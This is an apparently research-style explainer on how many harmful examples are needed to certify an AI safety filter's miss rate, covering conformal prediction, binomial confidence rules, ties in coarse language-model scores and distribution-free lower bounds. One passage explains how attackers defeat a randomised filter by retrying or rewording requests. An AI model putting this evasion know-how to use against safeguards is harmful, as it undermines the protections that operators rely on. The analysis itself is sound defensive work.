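Splitting scarce harmful examples between training and calibration also leaves fewer for each. A developer who has 12,000 and trains on half has only 6,000 for calibration, which leaves k at zero. *Full* conformal prediction, the original form of the method, uses every example for both purposes. The developer adds each new input to the training set as if it were harmful, retrains the classifier, and ranks the input's score among those of the harmful examples. With all 12,000 in the ranking, k would be 1. But this requires retraining for every request, which might be practical for a small probe but is infeasible for a large language model.

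### Other versions with the same floor

Conformal risk control extends the method to errors that come in degrees. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, demonstrate it on medical images, where a model may find most of a growth but miss part of it. For a filter that either catches or misses an input, their rule is to choose the highest threshold at which

(number of calibration examples missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

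Adding 1 counts the new input as a miss before its score is known. The proof starts with an imaginary developer who knows all n + 1 harmful scores, including the new one, and picks the highest threshold that misses at most a share ε of them. That choice does not depend on which input is new, so by exchangeability the chance of missing the new one is at most ε. The real developer, who counts the new input as a miss, never picks a higher threshold than the imaginary one. Lowering the threshold never adds misses, so the real developer's chance of missing the new input is also at most ε.

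Even with no calibration misses, the left-hand side is 1/(n + 1), so a target of 1 in 10,000 requires n ≥ 9,999, and with fewer examples the rule flags everything. Partial credit does not lower this minimum, because the added term is based on the largest loss a single input could cause, which is 1 for a wholly missed attack. In the image example, with 1,000 calibration images and a looser target of 10 percent, the added term was only a minor correction, and the average miss rate over 1,000 random splits was 9.87 percent.

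The proof also depends on misses never increasing as the threshold falls. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose *CARE* system checks AI-written medical summaries, warn that adding a second condition after calibrating the first can break the guarantee. A safety developer would make this mistake by calibrating one classifier and then, to reduce false alarms, blocking only requests that a second classifier also flags.

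*CARE* also shows this fallback in practice. One part of the system highlights sentences in a patient's records that the summary may have wrongly left out. It uses a high-confidence test that needs at least 19 calibration documents at a target of 15 percent. With 15 documents, the system had to highlight every sentence, an average of 358 per case on one set of hospital discharge records. With 25 documents, it could certify a real threshold but still highlighted about 330 sentences, so meeting the minimum did not make the tool much more useful.

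Luo and colleagues state the method as a decision about one new input. In their robot systems, a low score means danger, so the steps of their Algorithm 1 appear here with the score direction reversed to match a safety filter.

1. Count the harmful calibration examples that score higher than the new input.
2. Add a random whole number between zero and the number of harmful examples that tie with it.
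3. Add 1 and divide by n + 1 to get q.
4. Flag the input if q ≤ 1 − ε.

Their Proposition 1 bounds the miss rate at ε + 1/(1 + n). For a new harmful input, q is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), ..., 1. The filter misses the input when q is above 1 − ε. The number of values above 1 − ε is ε(n + 1) rounded up, which is at most ε(n + 1) + 1. Dividing by n + 1 gives the bound.

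Luo and colleagues call the term 1/(1 + n) the discretization error. To meet a target, the developer runs the algorithm with the target minus this error. With 9,999 examples and a target of 1 in 10,000, the difference is zero, so the algorithm flags everything. The developer needs 10,000 examples to avoid this, one more than with the rank rule. The two rules use the same rank unless n + 1 is an exact multiple of 10,000, as it is here. The discretization error is therefore almost entirely the loss from rounding k down.

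They also report that 1.5/ε − 1 unsafe examples were enough for good results in practice, which is 29 examples for ε = 5 percent and 14,999 for ε = 1 in 10,000. Since k is still 1 at that size, the examples beyond the minimum of 1/ε − 1 lower the upper bound on the miss rate but do not reduce false alarms.

### Ties and coarse scores

Many developers score inputs by asking a general-purpose language model to rate them. Such models tend to repeat a few round numbers, so ties matter more than they did with the finer scores considered so far. Bista and colleagues asked two such models for the probability that each email in a collection of about 40,000 was harmful. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 distinct values and GPT-4o gave 10, while BERT, a small language model the team trained for the task, gave 1,176.

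They used 2,000 legitimate emails to set thresholds for a range of target false-alarm rates, then measured the rates on test emails.

| Target false-alarm rate | BERT | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% |

BERT's rate follows the target fairly closely. GPT-4o's threshold is the same for every target from 0.1 to 1 percent, because the next lower threshold would include a whole block of emails with the same score. At the 1 percent target, GPT-4o caught only 56.4 percent of harmful emails. Two common ways of adjusting scores, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, did not help either language model, since neither method can separate emails with tied scores.

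To limit misses, the developer ranks harmful examples instead, and coarse scores lead to more false alarms. They can also force a threshold that flags everything, however many examples the developer has. Suppose a model gives its lowest score, 0.0, to 1 in 1,000 harmful emails. Among 9,999 harmful examples, about ten would score 0.0. Since k is 1, the threshold would be 0.0, which flags every email. With a million examples, k would be 100, but about 1,000 would score 0.0, so the threshold would still be 0.0. A filter can meet the target without flagging everything only if fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful inputs receive the lowest score.

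Some purpose-built filters have even coarser scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a filter that writes out about 238 tokens of reasoning before giving a verdict. The verdict is nearly settled by then, and 99.8 percent of the filter's scores are at zero or one. When the threshold was set for a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the filter kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. Any harmful input scored at zero is missed at every threshold except the one that flags everything.

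According to the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the unused part of the allowance is at most 1/(n + 1) plus the probability that the new input ties with a calibration example. With ten or eleven possible scores, a tie is almost certain, so this limit is too loose to be useful. Ties may have left much of the allowance unused in *CARE*. To score unsupported statements in summaries, it averages five ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives at most 11 distinct scores. At a 15 percent target, only 5.7 percent of radiology summaries had an unflagged error. With 350 calibration documents, rounding down can explain at most 0.3 percentage points of this 9.3-point gap, so ties probably explain most of it.

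Averaging several runs of the same model gives finer scores. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness in its answers. A single run gave 33 distinct scores, and at the 1 percent target the filter caught 28.5 percent of harmful emails, fewer than with the original ten scores. The average of three runs gave 105 distinct scores and caught 73.2 percent. More distinct scores help only if they also rank harmful emails above benign ones. Averaging three runs triples the running cost, and the developer must choose the number of runs before calibrating.

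Bista and colleagues also varied the size of the calibration set, using BERT and a 1 percent target. The false-alarm rate averaged 0.6 percent at every size from 100 to 2,000, but with 100 examples it varied so much between draws that some thresholds gave rates above the target. They recommend at least 1,000 examples, which is about ten times the floor of 99 for a 1 percent target. Even their smallest set was just above that floor. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times the floor would be about 100,000 harmful examples.

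### Deciding by coin toss

Randomisation can recover what ties and rounding waste. To break ties, the developer draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each input and computes

p = (L + U(E + 1)) / (n + 1),

where L is the number of harmful calibration examples that score lower than the input and E is the number that tie with it. The filter flags the input if p is greater than ε. For a new harmful input, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average miss rate is exactly ε for any sample size and any pattern of ties.

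When Bista and colleagues applied the same idea to false alarms, the share of harmful emails that GPT-4o caught at the 1 percent target rose from 56.4 to 80.0 percent. But 17.2 percent of its decisions depended on the random draw, and two runs with different draws disagreed on 7.0 percent of emails. With a target miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the gain can be much smaller. In the example with ten of 9,999 harmful emails scoring 0.0, the filter would pass one in eleven of the emails with that score and flag the rest. If nearly all benign emails score 0.0, the false-alarm rate falls only from 100 to about 91 percent.

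The developer can instead randomise once, when setting the threshold. With 15,000 harmful examples, ε(n + 1) is about 1.5, so the developer tosses a coin to choose between the lowest and second-lowest scores. The average miss rate is then 1 in 10,000, which uses the full allowance. With 999 examples, the developer would use the trivial threshold, which misses nothing, with probability 90 percent, and the lowest harmful score, which misses 1 in 1,000 on average, with probability 10 percent. The overall average is again 1 in 10,000. But if the draw selects the lowest harmful score, the developer knowingly deploys a filter whose expected miss rate is ten times the target.

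Randomising each decision avoids that problem but lets attackers get through by retrying. If a filter flags low-scoring inputs 90 percent of the time, an attacker whose request scores in that range has a 90 percent chance of getting through at least once in 22 attempts. The developer could make the filter repeat its first decision for identical text, but the attacker would only need to change a word. After an incident, the developer would also have to explain that the filter let a dangerous request through because of a random number, when it might have blocked an identical one a minute earlier.

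Bista and colleagues kept their deployed rule deterministic so that the same email always gets the same treatment. Angelopoulos and Bates note that practitioners usually leave out random tie-breaking. Leaving it out makes a safety filter more cautious, because ties can then only push the average miss rate below the bound, but it also causes more false alarms.

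## Does the guarantee hold for the threshold you deploy, or only on average?

The conformal rule limits the miss rate averaged over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but the developer draws one set and deploys one threshold. With 9,999 harmful examples, a threshold set at the lowest score misses 1 in 10,000 harmful inputs on average, but 37 percent of calibration sets give a threshold that misses more than that. To be 95 percent confident that the deployed threshold misses no more than 1 in 10,000, the developer needs 29,956 examples, the same number needed to check a threshold fixed beforehand.

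### How far one threshold can stray

Suppose the n harmful calibration examples are independent draws and their scores are continuous, so that none tie. For each example, the share of all harmful inputs that score below it is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of scores. A threshold placed at the k-th lowest score misses the harmful inputs that score below it, so its miss rate is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform random numbers, which has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

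The mean of this distribution is k/(n + 1), the conformal bound. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the average guarantee controls only the mean, while the tail determines how often a calibration set is unfavourable. (If scores tie, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the miss rate tends to be no higher than the Beta distribution implies.)

With n = 9,999 and k = 1, the miss rate exceeds x only if all 9,999 uniform numbers exceed x, which has probability (1 − x)^9,999. This probability is 37 percent for x = 1 in 10,000, 13.5 percent for 2 in 10,000 and 5 percent for 3 in 10,000. Half of all calibration sets give a miss rate below 0.7 in 10,000, but sets with higher miss rates raise the average to 1 in 10,000.

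A follow-up test of similar size reveals little about which kind of set the developer drew. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that error rates on a finite test set vary more than the Beta distribution implies, because the test set is also a random sample. On 10,000 new harmful inputs, the threshold just described would miss none about half the time and three or more about an eighth of the time. A filter known to miss exactly 1 in 10,000 would miss three or more 8 percent of the time, so the two are hard to tell apart.

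At looser targets the problem is often small enough to ignore. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, because with a 10 percent error target the actual error rate is then typically between 8 and 12 percent. The standard deviation in that case is about a tenth of the target, and a developer would need about 1.1 million harmful examples to get the same relative precision with a target of 1 in 10,000.

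Small calibration sets are a problem at looser targets too. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues consider models that stand in for expensive engineering simulations in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025). An aircraft designer may want a separate error guarantee for each region of the airframe but have only a few simulated cases for some regions. They argue that the average guarantee loses much of its relevance with so few cases, and propose a guarantee for the specific predictor the designer obtains.

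The Beta distribution at least limits how bad an unlucky threshold can be, which an average guarantee alone does not do. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe the worst case, in which a method fails completely on a small share of datasets and never errs on the rest. With a target miss rate of 1 in 10,000, one developer in 10,000 could deploy a filter that misses every harmful example, and the average guarantee would still hold.

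Full conformal prediction, which reuses every example for both training and calibration, can provably come close to this worst case with a learning algorithm constructed for the purpose. The proof has a correction term that exceeds a target of 1 in 10,000 until the sample reaches tens of billions, so it does not show that the method would fail at realistic sizes. But it does rule out a general high-confidence guarantee for full conformal prediction. A developer who wants such a guarantee should keep a separate calibration set.

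### A rank that works with high confidence

To derive the condition for a high-confidence guarantee, let q be the score below which exactly a share ε of harmful inputs fall. A threshold at the k-th lowest calibration score misses more than ε only if it lies above q. That happens only if at most k − 1 calibration scores fall below q. Each score falls below q with probability ε, independently of the others, so the number that do has a binomial distribution. The developer therefore needs

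P(Bin(n, ε) ≤ k − 1) ≤ δ.

This is Proposition 2b in Vovk's paper on conditional validity. For continuous scores, any rank that violates the condition also violates the guarantee. Tied scores can only make the threshold safer.

The Clopper–Pearson limit gives the same condition. A threshold at rank k misses k − 1 of the n calibration examples, and the upper limit for k − 1 misses is at most ε exactly when the inequality holds. For k = 1, the inequality is (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, which requires 29,956 examples. For k = 2, it requires 47,437, the same number needed to check a fixed threshold with one miss allowed.

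Choosing a threshold by the rank rule needs no more statistical correction than checking a fixed one, even though choosing the best of several candidates usually does. In a check, the developer fixes the threshold and the number of misses is random, whereas the rank rule fixes the number of misses and leaves the threshold random. A fixed threshold passes the check exactly when it is no higher than the k-th lowest calibration score, so the rank rule finds the highest threshold that would pass. Because lowering a threshold never adds misses, every possible false certificate comes from the same event, q falling below the k-th lowest score.

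A fixed threshold can fail its check, but the rank rule always gives a developer a threshold if they have enough examples. That threshold has to meet the target in 95 percent of draws, so its mean miss rate is below the target. With 29,956 examples, the mean is 0.33 in 10,000, a third of the target.

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, object that conformal methods average over unobserved datasets, although the developer has one dataset in hand. They treat the unknown loss as a random quantity given the data and derive an upper bound on it that does not depend on a prior over loss distributions. For a filter that misses k − 1 of n examples, their bound has the same Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. The conformal rule uses only the mean of this distribution. Using its 95th percentile again requires 29,956 examples.

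Other fields use the same calculation. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) studies which states a control system can reach, and it inverts the Beta distribution to find the calibration size needed for a chosen confidence. In *Conformal Tradeoffs*, Zwart (2026) calls the procedure the Small-Sample Beta Correction and applies it to each class separately. Zwart also advises measuring a deployed rule's other error rates on a separate audit set. If a safety filter's threshold depends only on harmful examples, the benign examples can serve as the audit set for measuring false alarms.

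The guarantee fails if the developer calibrates repeatedly and keeps the most convenient result. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives an exact formula for how much this weakens the average guarantee. If a developer draws five sets of 9,999 harmful examples, computes the rank-1 threshold from each and keeps the highest, the average miss rate is about 2.3 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a single set. With five sets of 29,956, the chance that the highest threshold's miss rate exceeds the target is 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single set. The developer can validly pool the five sets instead, which uses the data better because 149,780 examples allow a threshold at rank 9.

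### The umbrella algorithm

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) turns the binomial condition into a procedure for any classifier that produces a score. In Neyman–Pearson classification, the user limits the more serious of two errors and then makes the other as small as possible. Here the more serious error is missing a harmful input. When higher scores mean more harmful inputs, the paper's umbrella algorithm works as follows.

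1. Split the harmful examples at random into two halves.
2. Train the classifier on one half together with the benign examples.
3. Score the n harmful examples in the other half and sort them.
4. For each rank k, compute the probability that a threshold there exceeds the target, P(Bin(n, ε) ≤ k − 1).
5. Place the threshold at the highest rank for which this probability is at most δ.

If even the lowest score fails the condition in step 5, the sample is too small. With ε and δ both at 5 percent, the minimum is 59 held-out harmful examples. Two other minimums are swapped in the paper. The correct sizes are 29 for a 10 percent target at 95 percent confidence and 45 for a 5 percent target at 90 percent confidence. For the running target, the minimum is 29,956 held-out examples, or 59,912 in total if half are used for training. A developer who trained on a smaller share would need fewer in total.

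Tong and colleagues also allow several random splits, with the resulting classifiers voting on each input. Their proof covers only a single split. They support voting with simulations, where it kept the serious error under control and reduced the other error.

A simulation compared the umbrella algorithm with the common practice of picking the threshold whose observed error rate just meets the target. It used 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 points divided about equally between two bell-shaped score distributions, and a target of 5 percent. Only about half of the thresholds set by the observed rate had a true error rate below 5 percent, and estimating the error by five-fold cross-validation gave the same result. This is consistent with the binomial formula, which gives about a 55 percent chance that the true rate exceeds 5 percent when 25 observed errors are allowed in 500 examples. The umbrella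 algorithm met the target in at least 95 percent of the datasets.

One of their applications used public data from the Early Warning Project, which tries to predict state-led mass killings. The data contained 60 onsets among 6,365 usable observations. Holding out half of the onsets leaves 30, too few to certify a miss rate below 7.4 percent at 90 percent confidence, however good the classifier is. Tong and colleagues suggested that a miss-rate limit of 20 percent might be reasonable if political scientists wanted a false-alarm rate of at most 40 percent.

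### Does high confidence cost three times as much, or thousands?

For a target miss rate of ε, an average guarantee needs on the order of 1/ε examples, and a simple bound from Vovk shows that the sample for a high-confidence guarantee also grows only as 1/ε. Luo and colleagues later argued that a high-confidence guarantee needs on the order of 1/ε² examples. At a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, it would then need a hundred million examples, compared with ten thousand for the average guarantee. Their 1/ε² figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin they describe as the tightest possible up to constants. That is true for error rates near one half but not for rates near zero.

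With exact limits, the minimum number of harmful examples needed to certify a miss rate of ε is about 1/ε for an average guarantee and ln(1/δ)/ε for a guarantee that holds with confidence 1 − δ. Whatever the target miss rate, the high-confidence guarantee needs about ln(1/δ) times as many examples, which is 3.0 times as many at 95 percent confidence, 4.6 at 99 percent and 6.9 at 99.9 percent.

At the 5 percent miss rate that Luo and colleagues use as an example, the average guarantee needs 19 examples, the exact high-confidence guarantee needs 59, and one based on Hoeffding's inequality needs 600. They are right that catching 30 dangerous situations out of 30 cannot establish a 5 percent miss rate with high confidence, but catching 59 out of 59 would be enough.

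The difference between what the two guarantees require shrinks as the sample grows. The table compares them at the same rank for a target miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Rank k | Examples for the average guarantee | Share of those thresholds above target | Examples for 95% confidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 37% | 29,956 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 19,999 | 41% | 47,437 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 59,999 | 45% | 105,128 | 1.8 |
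| 11 | 109,999 | 46% | 169,619 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 999,999 | 49% | about 1.17 million | 1.2 |

When the guarantee holds only on average, the chance that the deployed threshold exceeds the target miss rate rises towards one half with more data, as in Tong and colleagues' simulation. But the size of the excess shrinks. The worst 5 percent of thresholds miss at least 3 in 10,000 harmful examples at rank 1, and at least 1.2 in 10,000 at rank 100.

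Hoeffding's inequality is still used to choose thresholds. *IntroConformal* (2026) applies it to a filter that removes doubtful claims from descriptions of images, with a limit of 17 percent on false claims among those kept. The loss is a fraction rather than a hit or a miss, so the binomial limit does not apply directly. The share of false claims can also rise or fall as the threshold moves, so the method must correct for testing many thresholds. A miss rate moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, so a safety developer who copied the method would get a looser bound than necessary, from both the inequality and the correction.

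### When an average guarantee is enough

Luo and colleagues suggest that whether correlated failures matter depends on how many failures one user is likely to face. Most drivers have at most one collision in their lives, so a driver has little reason to care whether the warning system's failures are correlated. A company with a large fleet has more reason to worry, because many of its cars could fail together. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) suggests that a guarantee that holds with high probability over the calibration data may be more relevant in practice than one that holds only on average.

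By this test, the provider of a widely used AI system resembles the fleet owner. The same threshold applies to every harmful request, so an unlucky calibration set raises the miss rate for all of them. Suppose a million harmful requests arrive over the life of a filter. A rank-1 threshold from 9,999 examples misses 100 of them on average, but for one calibration set in twenty the expected number is 300 or more. With 29,956 examples, the average falls to 33, and for one set in twenty the expected number is 100 or more.

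There is still a good case for the average guarantee. If each missed request does about the same harm and the developer wants to minimise expected harm, only the mean miss rate matters, and the conformal bound already averages over calibration draws. Good and bad draws also largely cancel out for a developer who recalibrates every month on fresh examples, or a regulator who oversees hundreds of independently calibrated filters. Luo and colleagues add that a company can insure against a bad draw. The case is weaker when harm grows faster than the number of misses, or when a buyer wants assurance about one particular filter.

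They also count it as an advantage that the average guarantee always holds, while the high-confidence one holds only with probability 1 − δ. This comparison is misleading because both are theorems about the procedure that chooses the threshold. Under the average guarantee, the chosen threshold's miss rate can exceed the target far more often than one time in twenty, which is the limit under the high-confidence guarantee with δ = 0.05.

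A better argument for the average guarantee is that it needs only exchangeability, so it still applies when new inputs are correlated. The binomial condition assumes that calibration examples are drawn independently, and its certified miss rate applies to future inputs from the same source. When many inputs come from one drive or one attack campaign, the miss rate within that group can be far from the certified rate. Luo and colleagues found no strong correlation between failures in two driving datasets, but people who attack AI systems share methods that work, so their attempts are more likely to succeed together.

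### A guarantee for the chosen threshold only

Coppola and Mazo warn that the theorem behind the rank rule cannot be used as a confidence interval for the failure rate of a fixed system. They found three papers on control systems that used it that way.

In the paper's example with two test runs, the method predicts "no failure" unless both runs failed, in which case it gives an uninformative prediction that cannot be wrong. If an engineer will tolerate a failure rate of up to 80 percent, the theorem guarantees that, for at least 64 percent of possible pairs of runs, the prediction will be right at least 20 percent of the time. If the true failure rate is 90 percent, the prediction "no failure" is right only 10 percent of the time, which is too low. The theorem still holds because both runs fail 81 percent of the time, and the prediction for those pairs is always right.

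The theorem does not support claiming, after one failure and one success, 64 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 80 percent. Coppola and Mazo also stress that the engineer must choose the tolerated rate before seeing the data. One of the three papers does not meet this requirement.

The binomial sum is still the same as in a Clopper–Pearson limit. If the engineer claims a rate of at most 80 percent after one or no failures, and claims nothing after two, they will make a false claim at most 36 percent of the time. This test is valid because of the binomial argument, and only if two failures count as failing it.

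For a safety filter, the uninformative prediction is to flag everything. Suppose a vendor's filter gives only two scores, "harmful" and "benign". If too many harmful calibration examples score "benign", the rank rule places the threshold at the lower score and flags all traffic. The guarantee covers this outcome, but the vendor can't use it to advertise the certified miss rate while still shipping the original filter.

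### The price in false alarms

A weak classifier or a small sample leads to more false alarms, whichever guarantee the developer chooses. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and harmful scores follow N(6,1). A developer who knew these distributions would set the threshold at 2.28, where the filter misses 1 in 10,000 harmful inputs and flags 1.1 percent of benign ones.

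A developer who doesn't know the distributions has to set the threshold from the lowest harmful scores. With 29,956 examples and 95 percent confidence, the median threshold is 1.93 and the false-alarm rate there is 2.7 percent. On a million benign requests a day, that means about 16,000 extra false alarms. One calibration set in twenty gives a false-alarm rate above 8.7 percent.

These scores are unusually well behaved. Suppose instead that 1 harmful input in 20,000 is so well disguised that it scores like a benign one. A filter could miss all of these and still meet the target. The last column of the table shows the effect on false alarms.

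| Basis for the threshold | Harmful examples | Rank | Median false-alarm rate | With 1 in 20,000 disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known distributions | – | – | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Average guarantee | 9,999 | 1 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Average guarantee | 29,956 | 2 | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| 95% confidence | 29,956 | 1 | 2.7% | 54% |
| 95% confidence | 47,437 | 2 | 2.1% | 29% |
| 95% confidence | 169,619 | 11 | 1.5% | 3.4% |

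At rank 1, a single disguised example in the calibration set lowers the threshold into the range of benign scores, and a set of 29,956 has about a 78 percent chance of containing at least one. A benign example mislabelled as harmful would have the same effect. At rank 11, the filter can miss ten calibration examples, which is usually enough to cover the eight or nine disguised ones expected in a set of 169,619. The minimum sample is therefore enough for a valid certificate but may leave the filter unusable.

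Real classifiers can produce many false positives even at much looser targets. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) reports tests on a model that outlines tumours in medical images. When standard calibration guaranteed that the model would miss at most 1 percent of tumour tissue on average, false-positive rates reached 80 percent. Training the model to account for the calibration step reduced false positives by 23 to 42 percent on average across the targets tested.

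## Could a better distribution-free method need fewer examples?

A better distribution-free method would not reduce the number of examples needed for a high-confidence guarantee. With 1,000 harmful examples, any distribution-free method that certifies a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence must flag at least 94.5 percent of benign inputs on average, however good the classifier is. This limit disappears only at 29,956 examples, the number the exact binomial calculation already requires. For a guarantee that holds only on average, one unusual rule needs 3,679 examples instead of 9,999. With fewer than 3,679, every valid rule must flag some benign inputs for lack of evidence.

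### Hiding a cluster where the calibration set rarely shows it

Suppose a developer has a method that turns n harmful examples into a filter. The method may use any inequality, any number of benign examples and any amount of computation. It guarantees that, whatever the distribution of harmful scores, the filter's miss rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Let s be the score of any benign input, and let a be the probability that the method produces a filter that passes inputs scoring s.

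Now change the distribution of harmful inputs by replacing a share ε of them with disguised attacks that all score s. (Strictly, the share has to be a hair above ε, so that missing all of it breaks the target. The difference vanishes from the final bound.)

1. Each calibration example has probability 1 − ε of coming from the unchanged part, so all n do with probability (1 − ε)^n.
2. When they do, the calibration set looks exactly as it would have before the change, so the method passes score s with probability a.
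3. After the change, the method therefore passes score s with probability at least a(1 − ε)^n.
4. Whenever it does, the filter misses every disguised attack and exceeds the target. The guarantee allows this with probability at most δ.

Hence a(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, or

a ≤ δ / (1 − ε)^n.

With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the right-hand side is 0.05/0.905, or 5.5 percent. The same limit applies to every benign input, so the false-alarm rate, averaged over calibration sets, is at least 94.5 percent. The four steps don't depend on the quality of the classifier. Even if every real harmful input scores above 0.99 and every benign one below 0.01, 1,000 examples cannot rule out a small cluster of attacks with low scores.

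Giving the method the full text instead of a score does not help. Unless a benign request is already among the labelled examples, the data cannot rule out that its exact wording is harmful. Ruling that out would require assuming that similar texts have similar labels, and a distribution-free method does not assume this.

The bound reaches 100 percent, and so stops restricting the method, when (1 − ε)^n falls to δ. This is the zero-miss condition, so the impossibility result stops applying at exactly the sample size where the rank rule first gives a usable threshold.

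Below that size, a method can attain the bound, but not usefully. With 1,000 examples, the developer could randomly place the threshold at the lowest harmful score 5.5 percent of the time and flag everything otherwise. A threshold at the lowest of 1,000 harmful scores exceeds the target miss rate 90.5 percent of the time, so the overall risk of a false certificate is the promised 5 percent. But about nine in ten of the thresholds that don't flag everything would exceed the target miss rate.

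### The same argument for an average guarantee

Suppose instead that the method promises only an average miss rate of at most ε, for independent draws from any distribution. Hide a share h of the harmful inputs at the benign score s, where h need not equal ε. The method then passes s with probability at least a(1 − h)^n, and each time it does, the miss rate is at least h. The average miss rate is therefore at least a·h(1 − h)^n, which gives

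a ≤ ε / (h(1 − h)^n).

This holds for every h, so the tightest limit comes from the h that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is 1/(n + 1). A larger cluster would show up in the calibration set too often, and a smaller one would do too little damage. At that value (1 − h)^n is just above 1/e, where e is about 2.718, so

a ≤ e · ε · (n + 1).

With 1,000 examples and a target of 1 in 10,000, the method can pass a benign input at most 27 percent of the time.

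The table shows the lowest false-alarm rate, averaged over calibration sets, that any valid method can guarantee at this target. The middle column applies to methods whose average guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data, including dependent data.

| Harmful examples | 95% confidence, independent draws | Average guarantee, exchangeable data | Average guarantee, independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
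| 1,000 | 94.5% | 90.0% | 72.8% |
| 3,000 | 93.3% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| 3,679 | 92.8% | 63.2% | 0 |
| 9,999 | 86.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 63.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 29,956 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero means only that the argument no longer forces false alarms. A weak classifier will still produce plenty.

### Luo and colleagues' conjecture

The middle column comes from a limit that Luo and colleagues proved in their Proposition 2 for a narrower class of rules, those that use only the order of the scores. Such a rule counts how many harmful calibration examples score above the new input. With probability γ it decides from that count, and otherwise it flags the input. A new harmful input is equally likely to produce any of the n + 1 possible counts, so if the rule passes inputs at even one count, its miss rate is at least γ/(n + 1). It passes a benign input with probability at most γ. Meeting the target miss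 rate ε requires γ ≤ (n + 1)ε, so the false-alarm rate is at least 1 − (n + 1)ε.

Luo and colleagues conjecture that the same limit holds for all rules, including those that use the actual values of the scores. Whether they are right depends on which data the guarantee has to cover.

They assume only exchangeability, and under that assumption a variant of the hidden-cluster argument proves the conjecture. Take n ordinary harmful examples, add one disguised attack that scores s, and shuffle all n + 1. The shuffled sequence is exchangeable, like random draws from an archive that contains exactly one disguised attack. With probability 1/(n + 1), the disguised attack comes last and becomes the new input. The calibration set then contains only ordinary examples, so the rule passes the attack with probability a. The overall chance of a miss is therefore at least a/(n + 1). The overall chance must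 not exceed ε, so a ≤ (n + 1)ε for any rule. The randomised threshold described earlier for 999 examples attains this limit.

*Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (Vovk, 2025) credits Ilia Nouretdinov with the observation that any method that is valid for all exchangeable data and ignores the order of the calibration examples is essentially conformal. With n calibration examples, a conformal p-value can never fall below 1/(n + 1), which Vovk calls the "fundamental limitation of conformal prediction".

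If the examples are independent draws, however, the conjecture is false. *Inductive randomness predictors* (Vovk, 2025) analyses a kind of rule that provides a counterexample. In a safety filter, the developer would fix a threshold before seeing the calibration set, deploy it if it catches all n harmful examples, and flag every input otherwise. If the threshold's true miss rate is p, the average miss rate is p(1 − p)^n, because the filter misses nothing when the check fails. This average is highest at p = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 0.37/n, so meeting a target of 1 in 10,000 needs 3,679 harmful examples. If the threshold happens to separate harmful from benign inputs perfectly, the filter raises no false alarms, whereas the conjecture would require a false-alarm rate of at least 63 percent with that many examples.

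The leftover factor of e is therefore real. *Set and functional prediction* (Vovk, 2025) uses bets against a prediction to show that this factor is also the most that independence can add on average. After n catches in a row, consider a valid bet against the prediction that the next harmful input will be caught. If that input is missed, the bet can pay about n times the stake when the data are merely exchangeable, and about e·n times when they are independent.

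A developer should be cautious about claiming this reduction in examples. Suppose the fixed threshold misses 2.7 in 10,000 harmful inputs. It passes a check on 3,679 examples 37 percent of the time, and every filter deployed after a pass exceeds the target miss rate. The average miss rate is 1 in 10,000 only because the other 63 percent of checks end with a filter that flags everything. Most developers would try another threshold after a failed check, which would void the guarantee.

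Vovk notes that the rule is inflexible because the calibration data are not used to choose the threshold. Allowing one miss raises the requirement to about 8,400 examples, which is still below the conformal minimum. Vovk also proves that every split conformal method is inadmissible, meaning some other rule is never worse and sometimes better. The proof adds the fixed-threshold check to the conformal rule at one arbitrary score, and Vovk leaves open whether any improved rule would be clearly more useful.

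### Published lower bounds

The high-confidence limit has a close relative in learning theory that dates from 1989. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) attributes it to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth. They showed that a learner needs at least

((1 − ε)/ε) · ln(1/δ)

labelled examples to be sure, with probability 1 − δ, of an error rate of at most ε on any distribution. Their learner has to discover a classification rule, whereas the safety developer already has a classifier, but the number is almost the same. For the running target it is 29,954.

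Later work extended the result without weakening it. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) notes that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error below a bound proportional to ln(1/δ)/n. According to *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016), even a quantum computer that receives its examples as quantum states needs at least on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε of them.

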